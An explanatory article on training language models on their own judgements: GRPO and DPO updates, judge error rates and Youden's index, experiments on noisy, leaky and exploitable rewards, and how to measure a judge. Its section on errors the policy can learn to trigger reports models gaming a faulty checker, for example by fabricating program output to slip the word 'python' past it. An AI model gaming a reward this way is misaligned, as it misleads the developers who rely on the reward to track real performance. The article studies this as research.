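# Training language models on their own judgements: how reliable self-evaluation is, and what reasoning and repeated sampling add

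## What it means to train a model on its own judgements

A large language model first learns to predict text from a very large body of writing. In a later stage of training, it attempts questions and tasks, each attempt receives a score, and the training procedure adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring attempts more probable. The score usually comes from a source outside the model, such as a person's rating, an answer key, or a test that a program must pass. In training on self-evaluation, the same model or a copy of it judges the answers, and its judgements are used as the scores.

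The *policy* is the model being trained, which produces the answers, and the *judge* is the model that evaluates them. A *reference-free* judge sees the question and the answer but no correct solution. A *gold label* is a verdict from outside the model that researchers treat as true, such as an answer key, a test run or an expert's grade. Training on self-evaluation uses no gold labels in the reward, but researchers still need them to measure how good the judge was.

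The main reason to train a model on its own judgements is that human judgement is scarce. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, point out that human evaluation costs more as models write longer chains of reasoning, and that evaluators may need a model's help to spot errors near or beyond expert level. Answer keys cover much of mathematics, but essays have none. A stronger model could do the grading, but a developer whose model is already at the frontier has no stronger model to use, as Song, Zhang and colleagues observe in *Mind the Gap* (2024).

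### One round, from question to update

A shop sells pens at 3 dollars each and takes 2 dollars off any order of five or more. What do seven pens cost? The correct answer is 19 dollars. Someone who forgets the discount gets 21, and someone who takes it off every pen gets 7.

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) breaks a round of training into four steps. First, the policy answers the question several times. The attempts differ because it picks each word partly at random, so four attempts might end in 19, 21, 19 and 7. The judge then gives each attempt a reward, here 1 for "correct" and 0 for "incorrect". Next, a normalising step converts the rewards into *advantages*, which measure how well each attempt did compared with the others. Finally, the update makes attempts with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable.

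This recipe is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The normalising step is

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

If the judge accepts both 19s and rejects the rest, the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so the right answers get +1 and the wrong ones −1. If the judge also accepts 21 by mistake, the mean rises to 0.75, the standard deviation falls to 0.43, and all three accepted answers get +0.58 while 7 gets −1.73. The update then pushes the policy towards 21 as hard as towards each 19, and nothing later in the round corrects this, because the formula uses only the rewards.

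If the judge accepts all four answers, or none, every advantage is zero and the question contributes nothing. Gupta and Joshi (2026) note that such groups are common even when the checker is right, in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of faulty reward signals. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that GRPO often needs many samples per question because each answer is measured only against the other answers in its group; *DeepSeekMath* used 64. The full method also penalizes the model for drifting too far from a reference model.

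The other common update works on pairs. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from a preferred answer and a rejected one, say 19 and 7. Their method, DPO, raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one, measuring both against a reference model, normally the policy as it stood before this training. Write π for the policy's probability of an answer and ρ for the reference model's. DPO minimises

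−log σ( β × [ log(π/ρ) for the preferred answer − log(π/ρ) for the rejected answer ] )

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1 and β sets how tightly the reference model holds the policy back. A pair weighs more in the update when the policy has moved the wrong way on it. At the very start π equals ρ, and every pair has the same weight of one half.

Rafailov and colleagues developed DPO with human preferences in mind, but the formula is the same whoever supplies the preferences. If a judge prefers 21 to the right answer, 19, DPO trains the policy away from 19. DPO and GRPO place different demands on the judge. DPO typically trains on pairs collected beforehand, while GRPO keeps sampling new answers from the current policy, so its judge has to evaluate answers that change during training.

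### Four forms of self-evaluation

The simplest form of judgement is a score for a given answer. For example, the judge reads the pen question and the answer 21, and returns "incorrect" or 2 out of 10. GRPO can use these scores directly, and a developer can also turn them into preference pairs for DPO. However, the scores tend to cluster. When Song and colleagues asked models to score their own answers from 1 to 10, every model gave 10 most often.

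A judge can instead compare two answers, such as 19 and 21, and choose the better one. Song and colleagues extended this to larger groups of answers with a knockout tournament. A choice gives DPO the pair it needs, but it only shows which answer is better than the other. If 21 and 7 are both wrong, the judge still has to pick one, and the update will then reinforce a wrong answer.

A judgement can also be a probability that an answer is right. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) showed a model a question and one of its own answers, and asked whether the answer was (A) True or (B) False. They then read off the probability the model assigned to option A, which they called P(True). For the pen question, P(True) might be 0.85 for 19 and 0.40 for 21. A model can instead write out its confidence as a percentage, which may differ from the probability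 it assigns internally. A developer can use either number as the reward, or accept only answers that score above a threshold.

Sampled answers can also be compared for agreement, without asking for a verdict on any of them. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) had models write a *chain-of-thought*, meaning reasoning that comes before the answer. For the pens, a chain might say that seven pens at 3 dollars make 21, and the order is over five, so take off 2, which leaves 19. They sampled many chains for each question and kept the most frequent final answer, a method they called *self-consistency*. If ten attempts give 19 six times, 21 three times and 7 once, self-consistency returns 19. The idea is that different correct chains tend to reach the same answer, while mistaken ones tend to reach different answers. On GSM8K,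 a set of grade-school word problems, self-consistency with 40 samples per question raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B model from 56.5% to 74.4%.

A *majority-vote reward* uses this count to train the model. The six attempts that ended in 19 get a reward of 1, and the other four get 0. A simple program can do the counting if it can tell when two final answers are the same, which is easy for numbers and hard for essays. If 21 had been the most common answer, the attempts that ended in 21 would have been rewarded instead. Training on this reward can end in collapse.

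Developers can also apply self-consistency to judges. A judge can write a chain of thought before its verdict, and a developer can sample several verdicts and take the most common one or the average.

### Numbers that describe a judge

Suppose the policy answers the pen question 100 times and gets it right 60 times. The judge accepts 54 of the 60 correct answers and 12 of the 40 wrong ones. Its *true-positive rate* (TPR), the share of correct answers it accepts, is 54/60, or 0.90. Its *false-positive rate* (FPR), the share of wrong answers it accepts, is 12/40, or 0.30. The difference between the two rates, 0.60, is the judge's *discrimination*, also called Youden's index (J).

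A judge with higher accuracy can have a lower J. The judge in this example is right about 82 answers in 100. On an easier question, which the policy gets right 90 times out of 100, a judge that accepts every answer is right 90% of the time. But its TPR and FPR are both 1, so its J is zero and its verdicts contain no information about which answers to reinforce.

The developer decides what counts as correct. Gupta and Joshi point out that if the developer wants sound reasoning as well as a right final answer, then a response that reaches 19 by luck after muddled working is wrong, and accepting it is a false positive.

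Stated probabilities also need to be checked for *calibration*, which is how well they match frequencies. If a judge is well calibrated, 70% of the answers to which it gives a 70% chance are right. Good calibration doesn't guarantee good discrimination, or vice versa. A judge that assigns 60% to each of the 100 pen answers has perfect calibration, since 60 are right, but no discrimination. Another judge might assign 55% to every correct answer and 51% to every wrong one. Its calibration is poor, but a cut-off at 53% separates the correct answers from the wrong ones perfectly. Only discrimination matters for a reward that just ranks answers or applies a well-chosen cut-off. Calibration also matters when the probability itself is the reward, or when someone has to pick the cut-off without gold labels.

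### Why checking can be easier than producing

The usual argument for letting a model mark its own answer to the pens problem, even when it got the problem wrong, is that checking an answer is a different task from producing one. To check an answer of 19, the model can add back the discount of 2 and see whether the total, 21, equals seven times 3.

Song and colleagues made this measurable. Their *generation-verification gap* is the accuracy of the answers that survive the model's own filtering, minus the accuracy of its answers before filtering. In the pen example the judge accepts 66 answers, of which 54 are right. That is 82%, against 60% to begin with, so the gap is 22 percentage points. For accept-or-reject verdicts the gap follows from the quantities above:

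gap = p × (1 − p) × J / (share of answers accepted)

where p is the policy's accuracy on the question. The gap is positive exactly when J is positive. It also vanishes when the policy is always right or always wrong, since there is then nothing to sort.

Whether real models have such a gap depends on the task. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) distinguish computational, factual and aesthetic gaps in *The Future of Facts*. The computational gap covers problems like sudoku, where a completed grid is quick to check even if it took a long time to fill in. The factual gap resembles the difference between recalling a name and recognising it in a list. The aesthetic gap is the ability to prefer good writing without being able to produce it.

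Most models had trouble checking their own sudoku answers, even though the check is simple in principle. Song and colleagues gave models 288 four-by-four puzzles. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen-2, an open model from Alibaba, solved under 9% of them, and filtering its own answers added 17 points. The 7-billion-parameter version gained nothing. These models date from 2023 and 2024, and current ones are far stronger, but researchers still need to measure how much filtering helps a given model on a given task, whatever the model's size.

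On facts, the gap appears when a model has seen a fact in training, but not enough to produce it. Song and colleagues found a gap of less than one point on Natural Questions, a set of trivia questions, even for a model that answered 41% of them correctly. They argued that a model has either met a fact in training or not, so checking adds nothing. Davidson and colleagues later trained eight open models on invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, and found that every model could recognise a fact before it could produce it, though the gap usually closed with enough training.

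The two experiments also differed in where the wrong answers came from. Researchers supplied them in the invented-facts test, but on Natural Questions the model had to judge its own guesses, which is what self-evaluation requires and is probably harder. Davidson and colleagues also found that when they replaced a fact with a new version, the models produced the new answer but still accepted the old one, so a model in that state would reward both answers if it were used as the judge in training.

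Choosing the most common of several sampled answers can also improve accuracy, without any model reading the answers. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) reports that on three of its test sets, the majority answer was right more often than a single sampled answer. A majority-vote reward is meant to train the policy to close that gap.

The gap shrinks as a model trains on its own judgements. When Song and colleagues repeated the cycle of answering, filtering and retraining on GSM8K, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, by which point the model had learned what it could from its own judgements. The rate was similar for models of 7 to 72 billion parameters.

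### The self-rewarding loop

The best-known early version of the whole cycle is from Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*. They began with Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta, and fine-tuned it on 3,200 human-written examples of good answers and 1,630 examples of how to grade an answer. The loop then ran as follows:

1. A separate, fixed model wrote new prompts, and the model in training wrote four answers to each.
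2. The same model graded every answer from 0 to 5, adding points for qualities such as relevance and clarity and writing a short justification before the score. It graded each answer three times, and the researchers averaged the scores.
3. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers became a preferred and rejected pair. The researchers dropped ties.
4. DPO on these pairs produced the next model, which started the loop again.

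After two passes, the model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model of the time, had risen from 9.94% to 20.44%. GPT-4 judged the comparisons, so the figure measures improvement by another AI model's judgement. The model's grading also came to agree more closely with human rankings. But the model did not improve in mathematics or logical reasoning, and Yuan and colleagues concluded that the method mainly helped it make better use of what it already knew. The method also relied on some human judgement, since the grading examples had passed a check against human rankings.

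Later work addressed the weak points. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) describes a successor in which the model also judges its own judgements. In the paper's own method, the judge assesses mathematical solutions step by step.

### The same model or another one

In *strict* self-evaluation, the same weights produce the answers and judge them. *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization* (Zhu, Jiang et al., 2026) studies this arrangement, in which every update to the policy also changes the judge. A developer can instead use a frozen copy of the model as the judge, or a different model. Much of the literature on "AI feedback", including Constitutional AI, an early large-scale use of it, mixes these arrangements, and results from one do not automatically apply to another.

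One reason is that models have trouble detecting their own mistakes. Kadavath and colleagues found that models of every size could sort smaller models' answers into right and wrong more easily than their own. Song and colleagues varied the judge and the policy separately and found that the gap grew with the judge's capability and shrank with the policy's. So a good result with a strong judge and a weak policy probably overstates what the weak policy could do by judging itself.

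The other reason is that a judge's errors can feed back into training when the judge changes along with the policy. Zhu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, to give safe answers, and flipped some of its correct verdicts until only 72% agreed with GPT-5's, which served as the gold labels. They ran the training once with a judge that changed along with the policy and once with a frozen judge, and kept the first update identical. Between that update and the third round, answer quality fell by a further 12.8 points with the changing judge and 0.1 points with the frozen one. The experiment covered only one model and one task, but both runs started with the same errors, so nearly all of the later damage came from letting the judge change.

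## How accurate a judge must be before it can train a model

A judge that makes mistakes can still train a model, because each update depends on averages over many answers. If the judge accepts right answers more often than wrong ones, right answers earn more reward on average and the model learns to produce them more often. How many mistakes training can tolerate depends on their pattern. Random mistakes mostly slow training, while systematic mistakes, even if there are fewer of them, can teach the model to produce whatever the judge wrongly rewards.

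### The sign of J

Rad and colleagues worked out what random mistakes do under GRPO. They assume that the judge's TPR and FPR stay the same whatever an answer looks like. As before, p is the policy's accuracy on one question. The derivation takes three steps:

1. A right answer earns an average reward of TPR, and a wrong one earns FPR, so the difference between them is J. GRPO's normalising step divides this difference by the standard deviation of the rewards, s. So the average advantage of right answers exceeds that of wrong ones by J/s.
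2. The policy's preference for right answers is a single number, the log-odds of p. The update raises this number when right answers have the higher advantage. The average change is p(1 − p) × J/s, because a group only carries a comparison if it contains both right and wrong answers.
3. Converting log-odds back into a probability brings in another factor of p(1 − p), since a given change in log-odds barely moves a probability that is already close to 0 or 1.

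Together these give

rate of change of p = η × (J / s) × p² × (1 − p)²

where η is the learning rate. The standard deviation s is √(q(1 − q)), and q is the share of answers the judge accepts, p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR.

Every factor except J is positive as long as the policy is sometimes right and sometimes wrong, so the sign of J determines whether accuracy rises or falls. If J is positive, accuracy climbs towards 100%. If J is negative, wrong answers replace right ones, and if it is zero, the policy drifts. As Rad and colleagues point out, the size of J affects only how fast accuracy changes.

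The factor p²(1 − p)² is largest when the policy is right half the time and zero when the policy is never right. So even a perfect judge can't teach the policy an answer it never produces. The full version of the model allows for many right and wrong answers to the same question, which adds another positive factor but doesn't change the direction.

### A judge that passes mostly wrong answers

Suppose the policy answers a question correctly 20% of the time, and the judge has a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.3. Out of 100 answers, 20 are right, and the judge accepts 18 of them. It also accepts 24 of the 80 wrong ones, so 57% of the 42 answers it accepts are wrong.

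Training on this judge's verdicts still moves the policy toward right answers. J is 0.6, because the judge also rejects 56 wrong answers and only 2 right ones. With 42% of answers accepted, s is 0.49, so each accepted answer gets an advantage of +1.18 and each rejected answer gets −0.85. Averaged over the judge's verdicts, a right answer gets +0.97 and a wrong answer gets −0.24.

The gap between those averages is 1.22. A perfect judge would accept only the 20 right answers, so s would be 0.4 and the gap 2.5. The imperfect judge therefore trains the policy about half as fast.

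The slowdown gets worse towards the end of training. Once the policy is right 99% of the time, training is about a fifth as fast as with a perfect judge, since more than nine in ten of the answers this judge rejects are right. Rad and colleagues show that if a judge never rejects a right answer, the remaining error shrinks in proportion to 1/t², where t is training time. Otherwise it shrinks only in proportion to 1/t.

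To test the theory, they trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on about 10,000 Python problems. Unit tests supplied the true verdicts, and the researchers flipped some of them at random. The model solved 12.8% of validation problems before training. After 1,410 steps, averaged over five runs per setting, the results were:

| J | TPR | FPR | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 20.8% |
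| 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.2% |

The direction changes at a J of zero, as the equation predicts. The setup may have contributed to the collapse at −0.1, because it gave zero reward to answers that exceeded the length limit, which may have pushed the true J lower. The runs were also too short to show whether training with the noisy judges would eventually have reached 20.8%. The experiment therefore supports the claim about direction better than the claim about the final result.

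Two rows have the same J of 0.3 but different results, which the equation can explain by their different values of s. On a question that the policy gets right 13% of the time, J/s is 1.55 for the judge that rejects most right answers and 0.68 for the judge that accepts most wrong ones. Above 50% accuracy, the order reverses. So false acceptances do more harm than false rejections on hard questions, and less on easy ones. Rad and colleagues explain the difference by their late-training rates instead, but those rates favour the judge that accepts most wrong answers and never rejects a right one, which did worse here.

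These runs also left out the penalty for drifting from the reference model. With that penalty, accuracy levels off where the push from the reward balances the pull back to the reference model. A poor judge gives a weaker push, so accuracy levels off lower, and a developer who keeps the penalty can't make up the difference just by training longer.

### How much random error training tolerates

If a judge gets each verdict wrong with the same probability, J is 1 minus twice that probability. An error rate of 20% gives a J of 0.6, 40% gives 0.2, and 50% gives zero.

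Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, covered this range with Qwen3-8B. They trained the model on 374 short Python problems from the MBPP collection and tested it on 90 others. The reward was the share of a problem's three unit tests that the program passed. Each time a problem came up, they chose at random, with a set probability, whether to invert the test results for all 16 answers in its group.

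The model scored 0.487 before training. Averaged over two late checkpoints, it reached 0.890 with clean rewards, 0.884 with rewards inverted in 20% of groups, 0.870 with 30% and 0.806 with 40%. At 50% it fell to 0.355. The loss at 20% appears to be only 0.6 points, but the confidence interval allows for a loss of up to 2.9 points.

Inverting the results of a whole group does fairly little harm, because it exactly reverses the group's advantages. If 20% of groups are inverted, the average training signal keeps its direction and has 60% of the strength it would have without errors. Errors on individual answers did more harm, because they distort the comparison within a group. At a 10% error rate, inverting whole groups lowered the best score from 0.900 to 0.891, while inverting the results of individual answers lowered it to 0.864, though that last figure comes from only two runs. A judge that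 reads answers one at a time will make errors on individual answers, the more harmful kind.

Plesner and colleagues also varied the two error rates separately. When both were 50%, the test results contained no information about which programs worked. The best score was still 0.781, far above the starting point.

The most likely reason is that one part of the reward was never corrupted. An answer with no code block got a penalty of −0.25, regardless of the test results. Early answers often hit the length limit before they reached any code, so a model could raise its score a lot just by learning to finish. The design of the grid strengthened this signal because, on half of the draws, every answer with code got the same reward, and only the penalty separated answers within a group.

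The figure is also inflated because it comes from the best of many checkpoints, and it rests on a single random seed. In the main sweep, four seeds at 50% averaged 0.599 at their best checkpoints and 0.355 late in training. A developer who sees a score rise under a new judge should check how much of the rise comes from formatting.

Other experiments suggest that some models tolerate wrong rewards better than others. In one described by Gupta and Joshi, Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.0% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition mathematics problems, after training with the rewards for 40% of questions flipped, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were flipped, although J was still 0.4. In another experiment, random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on the same problems by 21.4 points, almost as much as correct rewards did, while models from other families gained little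 or got worse. Researchers still disagree about why, but one explanation is that the Qwen model had already seen the test problems. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, so other families may tolerate less error than the published results suggest.

Real judges also seem to need higher accuracy than random flips would suggest. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which judges that were at most 81% accurate left the policy worse than it started, while judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it. If an 81% accurate judge made errors at random and equally often on right and wrong answers, its J would be 0.62, about the level at which Qwen3-8B lost almost no performance.

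Plesner and colleagues saw something similar when they replaced the unit tests with models that predicted whether a program would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the policy's best score was 0.871. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it peaked at 0.704 and then fell to 0.652, while the rewards the judge gave kept rising. Both judges accepted more than 90% of the correct results, but a larger share of the results the smaller judge accepted were wrong. Each judge was tested in only one training run.

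### Errors that repeat

Unlike random flips, a real checker's errors repeat. If a weak test suite accepts a wrong program once, it will accept the same program every time, so the error doesn't average out over training.

Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, tested whether this kind of error does damage. Zhang preregistered the experiment, fixing the main hypotheses and the margin for success before collecting the data. Two sets of runs, with five seeds each, trained the same 1.5-billion-parameter coding model on the same 250 MBPP problems for 400 steps. The first set used the original tests, about three per problem, to compute rewards. The second used a separate collection of about 105 tests per problem. Zhang also used this larger collection to score the models from both sets on held-out problems.

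The leaky tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points but did almost no harm to the model. Training on the stronger tests gave a held-out score only 0.20 points higher, with an upper bound of 0.75, which is within the 1.5-point margin Zhang had set. About half of the falsely rewarded programs contained real errors, and for the rest the fault was in the extra tests or in how they ran.

A small sample of programs taken before training indicated which problems would produce false rewards. Zhang sampled 16 programs per problem from the untrained model and counted how many passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. This count had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the share of false rewards during training. False rewards stayed at about 15% of all rewards throughout training, so the policy was not learning to exploit the gaps in the original tests.

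There are two likely reasons. The leaks rewarded the same kinds of mistakes that the untrained model already made. And a wrong program that passes one problem's tests is usually useless on the next, so there was no general trick to learn. For two other small models, the false rewards fell in similar places. But 400 steps is a short run, and a larger model might find more to exploit.

### Errors the policy can learn to trigger

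Training goes much worse when the same trick gets wrong answers past the judge on every question. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained small models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. Their checker had one fault, which they varied between runs. In some runs, it accepted any answer that contained a particular word.

Gupta and Joshi report that accuracy reached 85.6% with a correct checker. It stalled at 64.3% when the word "Certainly" guaranteed acceptance, and fell to 0.6% when the word was "python".

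The difference came from what the model wrote around the word. Answers with "Certainly" mostly contained ordinary, correct working, but to get "python" into an answer, the model wrote what looked like a program and then made up its output. Egashira and colleagues found that the outcome depended mainly on how often the triggering behaviour appeared before training and whether answers with it were better or worse than average. When the behaviour went with bad answers, it led to collapse if it was common and usually died out if it was rare.

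Measuring J at the start is not enough to predict this. The false-positive rate can be very low at first, then climb towards 1 as the policy produces more of the trigger, which brings J close to zero. Even if J changes, the equation of Rad and colleagues still gives the direction at each moment, but it can't be used to forecast a whole run from one early measurement.

A checker that makes fewer errors can do more harm. Egashira and colleagues compared a checker that accepted any answer within a certain distance of the truth with one that accepted near misses only on one side of it. The one-sided checker accepted fewer wrong answers at the start but produced a worse model, probably because the model learned to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

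False rejections were much less dangerous. When the checker rejected every answer in English, a Qwen model at first had nearly all its right answers rejected. It then learned to answer in Chinese, and its accuracy rose.

### Shrinkage and misdirection

The contrast between leaky tests and trigger words suggests that errors matter most when they push the policy in the same direction on many questions. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) developed this idea into a theory and measured the effect in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*.

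A training step combines many questions into one update to shared weights. In batches of 64 questions or more, a question's own answers accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question, and the rest came from the other questions in the batch. A wrong reward on the pen question therefore has little effect on the model's answer about pens unless it adds to similar errors on other questions.

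They compare the update from any reward with the one that gold labels would have given on the same answers:

actual update = (1 − β) × gold update + misdirection

The *shrinkage*, β, is the fraction of the gold update that is lost, and it acts like a lower learning rate. The *misdirection* is the part of the update perpendicular to the gold update, and it moves the policy in a direction the gold labels would not.

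If each reward flips at random with probability ε, and ε is below one half, the expected update is the gold update multiplied by (1 − 2ε), so it shrinks but keeps its direction. This factor equals J, so the two theories agree for random flips. The remaining noise differs from question to question and averages out.

Other errors average out only if they are unrelated across questions. Adding B arrows that point in unrelated directions gives a total length that grows like √B, while arrows with a common direction give a total that grows like B. Gold updates do have a common direction, so in a large enough batch they outgrow any unrelated errors, however many there are. If the errors have a common direction too, the misdirection never falls below

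ε × (error size / gold size) × √(ρₑ / ρ_g)

as a fraction of the gold update. Here ε is the share of questions with a wrong label, the sizes are typical values for a single question, and ρₑ and ρ_g measure how well the errors and the gold updates line up across questions. A larger batch doesn't reduce this floor.

To test this, Wilson and colleagues took one set of answers from Qwen3-1.7B-Base, scored them with different rewards, and computed the update each reward would produce. They measured the cosine of the angle between each update and the gold one. A cosine of 1 means the same direction, 0 means a right angle, and −1 means the opposite direction. They corrected for sampling noise, which can push an estimate slightly above 1.

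| Reward | Wrong rewards | Cosine with gold |
|---|---|---|
| Gold labels, 20% flipped at random | 20.4% | 1.01 |
| Gold labels, 20% flipped by a length rule | 20.4% | 0.29 |
| Gold labels, 30% flipped by a length rule | 31.4% | −0.13 |
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 1.00 |
| Answer of one randomly chosen attempt | 18.9% | 0.96 |
| Learned reward model | not defined | 0.98 |
| Response length alone | not defined | −0.42 |

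The length rule rejected the longest right answers and accepted the shortest wrong ones. At a 20% error rate, it made as many errors as the random flips, but its errors all favoured short answers and turned the update about 73 degrees away from the gold direction. At a 31% error rate, the update pointed slightly against the gold direction, even though more than two thirds of the verdicts were still correct.

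The learned reward model was an existing model trained to score responses by preference. Its cosine of 0.98 (interval 0.974 to 0.991) falls slightly but measurably short of 1, equivalent to an angle of about 11 degrees. Its errors lined up across questions even more strongly than those of the length rule, so the damage depends on the size of the errors as well as their alignment, as the formula shows.

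Of the rewards compared, the reward model is the closest to a judge that reads answers and favours some over others, but Wilson and colleagues did not test a policy that grades its own answers in words. They measured the reward model's update only before training, when its error was 11 degrees. That error could grow once the policy learns which answers the reward model scores highly.

### Why majority-vote errors cancel

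Training on the majority-vote answers updated the model in almost exactly the same direction as the correct answers would have, even though the majority was often wrong. When Qwen3-4B-Base began training on a set of hard mathematics problems, the most common of its 16 answers to each problem was correct only about a third of the time.

The majority-vote reward is identical to the gold reward unless the majority is wrong, in which case it rewards a mistake that tends to be specific to that question. For example, a majority for 21 dollars on the pen question comes from forgetting the discount, while a wrong majority on a geometry problem comes from an unrelated mistake.

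The measurements fit this account. On questions where the majority answer was correct, the gold updates for pairs of questions had an average cosine of 0.022, while the majority vote's errors had an average of 0.0004, about the same as for a random reward. On questions where the majority was wrong, the figures were 0.0066 and 0.0002. The cosine between gold updates is small, but their common direction adds up over a batch. Wilson and colleagues estimate that it outweighs the differences between questions once a batch has about 40 or 50 questions, and their batches had 256. Across five Qwen and Llama models, the corrected cosine between the majority-vote and gold updates was between 0.997 and 1.013.

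Training on other questions can even correct a wrong majority. The first training batch contained 76 questions on which the majority was wrong but some answers were right. By a first-order estimate, the majority-vote update still made right answers more probable on 82% of these. Of 66 hard test problems outside the training set that had a wrong majority before training, 13 had a correct majority after 20 steps, about three times the rate that resampling alone would produce.

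### Why gold labels still did better

Training with majority vote and training with gold labels can lead to different accuracy even if every update points the same way. Wilson and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base once with each reward, using the same questions in the same order. They measured the accuracy of the most common of 64 sampled answers to each MATH-500 problem. It was 0.747 before training, and after 20 steps it was 0.772 with majority vote and 0.845 with gold labels.

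The two methods were much closer in single-answer accuracy, which rose 23.7 points with majority-vote training and 26.2 points with gold labels. Majority-vote training therefore mostly taught the model to give on its first attempt the answer it would have reached by voting, while gold labels also made the vote more accurate.

Wilson and colleagues could not fully explain the difference. Doubling the batch to 512 questions did not close the gap, which suggests that errors within each step were not the cause. The gap may be partly due to errors building up from one step to the next. Over nine steps, the average cosine between majority-vote errors was 0.03, compared with 0.001 for a random reward and 0.40 for the gold updates, so the majority-vote errors accumulated slightly faster than unrelated errors would. Much longer majority-vote runs can collapse, which a theory of single steps doesn't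 cover.

The result also depends on using votes from the current policy. When the researchers relabelled the step-20 answers with the majority answers of the original, untrained model, the labels were correct on 33% of questions, against 35% for the current policy's votes. But they delivered only 63% of the gold update, against 98%. By contrast, in the safety experiment of Zhu and colleagues, a frozen judge did less damage than one that changed with the policy. The two results need not conflict, because the judge in that experiment read the answers and began with faulty verdicts that training could make worse, whereas a vote only counts answers.

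The evidence for this account is narrow. Only one model, a Qwen model, went through full training, which lasted 26 steps. The cosines describe raw updates, before the optimizer rescales them. Some evidence also suggests that errors specific to each question can do harm. Gupta and Joshi describe a study that replaced gold labels with the model's own wrong answers. Accuracy fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the labels were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were.

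The theory also gives a reason to expect majority vote to fail on some subjects. A model that had never learned how bulk discounts work would get the pen question wrong, along with every other question about discounts. Its wrong majority answers would all push training in the same direction, so adding more discount questions to the batch would not help.

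## Measuring how well a model judges its own answers

A judge's true and false positive rates depend on which model wrote the answers and how hard the questions are, so a developer has to measure them on answers from the model being trained. This requires gold labels, but a few hundred can be enough, and the developer can use the same labels to check how reliable the judge's stated probabilities are.

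### Drawing and labelling a sample

The procedure has five steps:

1. Draw answers from the current policy, with the same kinds of question and the same sampling settings as in the training run.
2. Run the judge on each answer, with the prompt it will have in training.
3. Pick some of the answers at random and get gold labels for them, from people or programs that can't see the judge's verdicts.
4. Compute the TPR and FPR from the labelled answers.
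5. Repeat this for easy, medium and hard questions separately, and compare the judge's probabilities with how often the answers were right.

The random sample has to include rejected answers, because labelling only accepted answers shows how many of those are wrong, but not how many wrong answers the judge catches. A judge that rarely objects may also be missing most failures. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge that monitored a commercial transaction agent and caught only about a fifth of the failure patterns.

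Gold labels contain errors too. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) collected three human grades for each of 1,200 model answers, most of them to business and finance questions written by professionals. All three graders gave the same clear verdict on 54% of the answers. The researchers dropped the 14% that had no consensus or a consensus of "not sure". That is reasonable, but these answers are probably harder to judge than the rest, and a judge in training would still have to score them. The researchers also checked 40 reference answers that GPT-4 had written for MT-Bench, a popular benchmark, and found that 15 were wrong or reached the right result by invalid reasoning.

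### How many labels are enough

A rate measured on n answers has a 95% error bar of about 1.96 × √(rate × (1 − rate) / n). For the judge in the earlier examples, with a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.3, this gives:

| Answers with gold labels | TPR | FPR | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 right, 100 wrong | 0.90 ± 0.06 | 0.30 ± 0.09 | 0.60 ± 0.11 |
| 400 right, 400 wrong | 0.90 ± 0.03 | 0.30 ± 0.045 | 0.60 ± 0.05 |

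The smaller sample is more than enough to show that this judge's J is above zero, which is the condition for training in the right direction when errors are random. But it is too small to distinguish an FPR of 0.25 from one of 0.35. A weak judge needs more labels. If its true rates are 0.55 and 0.45, J is 0.1, and it takes about 190 right and 190 wrong answers to shrink the error bar on J to 0.1.

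The developer doesn't know in advance which answers are wrong, so the number of labels needed depends on the policy's accuracy. If the policy is right 20% of the time, 125 random answers will include about 100 wrong ones but only about 25 right ones, which doubles the error bar on the TPR to 0.12. If the policy is right 90% of the time, finding 100 wrong answers takes about 1,000 labels.

These figures assume that the answers are unrelated. Several attempts at one question often share a mistake, and the judge tends to accept all of them or none. Suppose the 100 wrong answers come from 20 questions, five from each, and the judge's verdicts within a question have a correlation of 0.5. They carry as much information as 33 unrelated answers, and the error bar on the FPR grows from 0.09 to 0.16. It is better to label one or two answers to each of many questions.

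If answers come in clusters, the developer can compute the error bar by resampling whole clusters. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) did this after GPT-5.4 had classified pairs drawn from different reviews of the same scientific paper as similar or not. On 164 pairs with gold labels, GPT-5.4 correctly classified 61 of the 70 similar pairs and 91 of the 94 others. The researchers resampled whole papers and redrew the two error rates each time, so the final interval reflected uncertainty about both the sample of papers and GPT-5.4's error rates.

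### Splitting the results by difficulty

J calculated over all questions together can be misleading. Suppose the policy gets 90 of 100 answers right on easy questions and 10 of 100 right on hard ones. A judge that accepts every answer to an easy question and rejects every answer to a hard one will accept 90 of the 100 right answers and 10 of the 100 wrong ones, so its overall J is 0.8. But within each question it gives right and wrong answers the same verdict, so GRPO would get no training signal from it.

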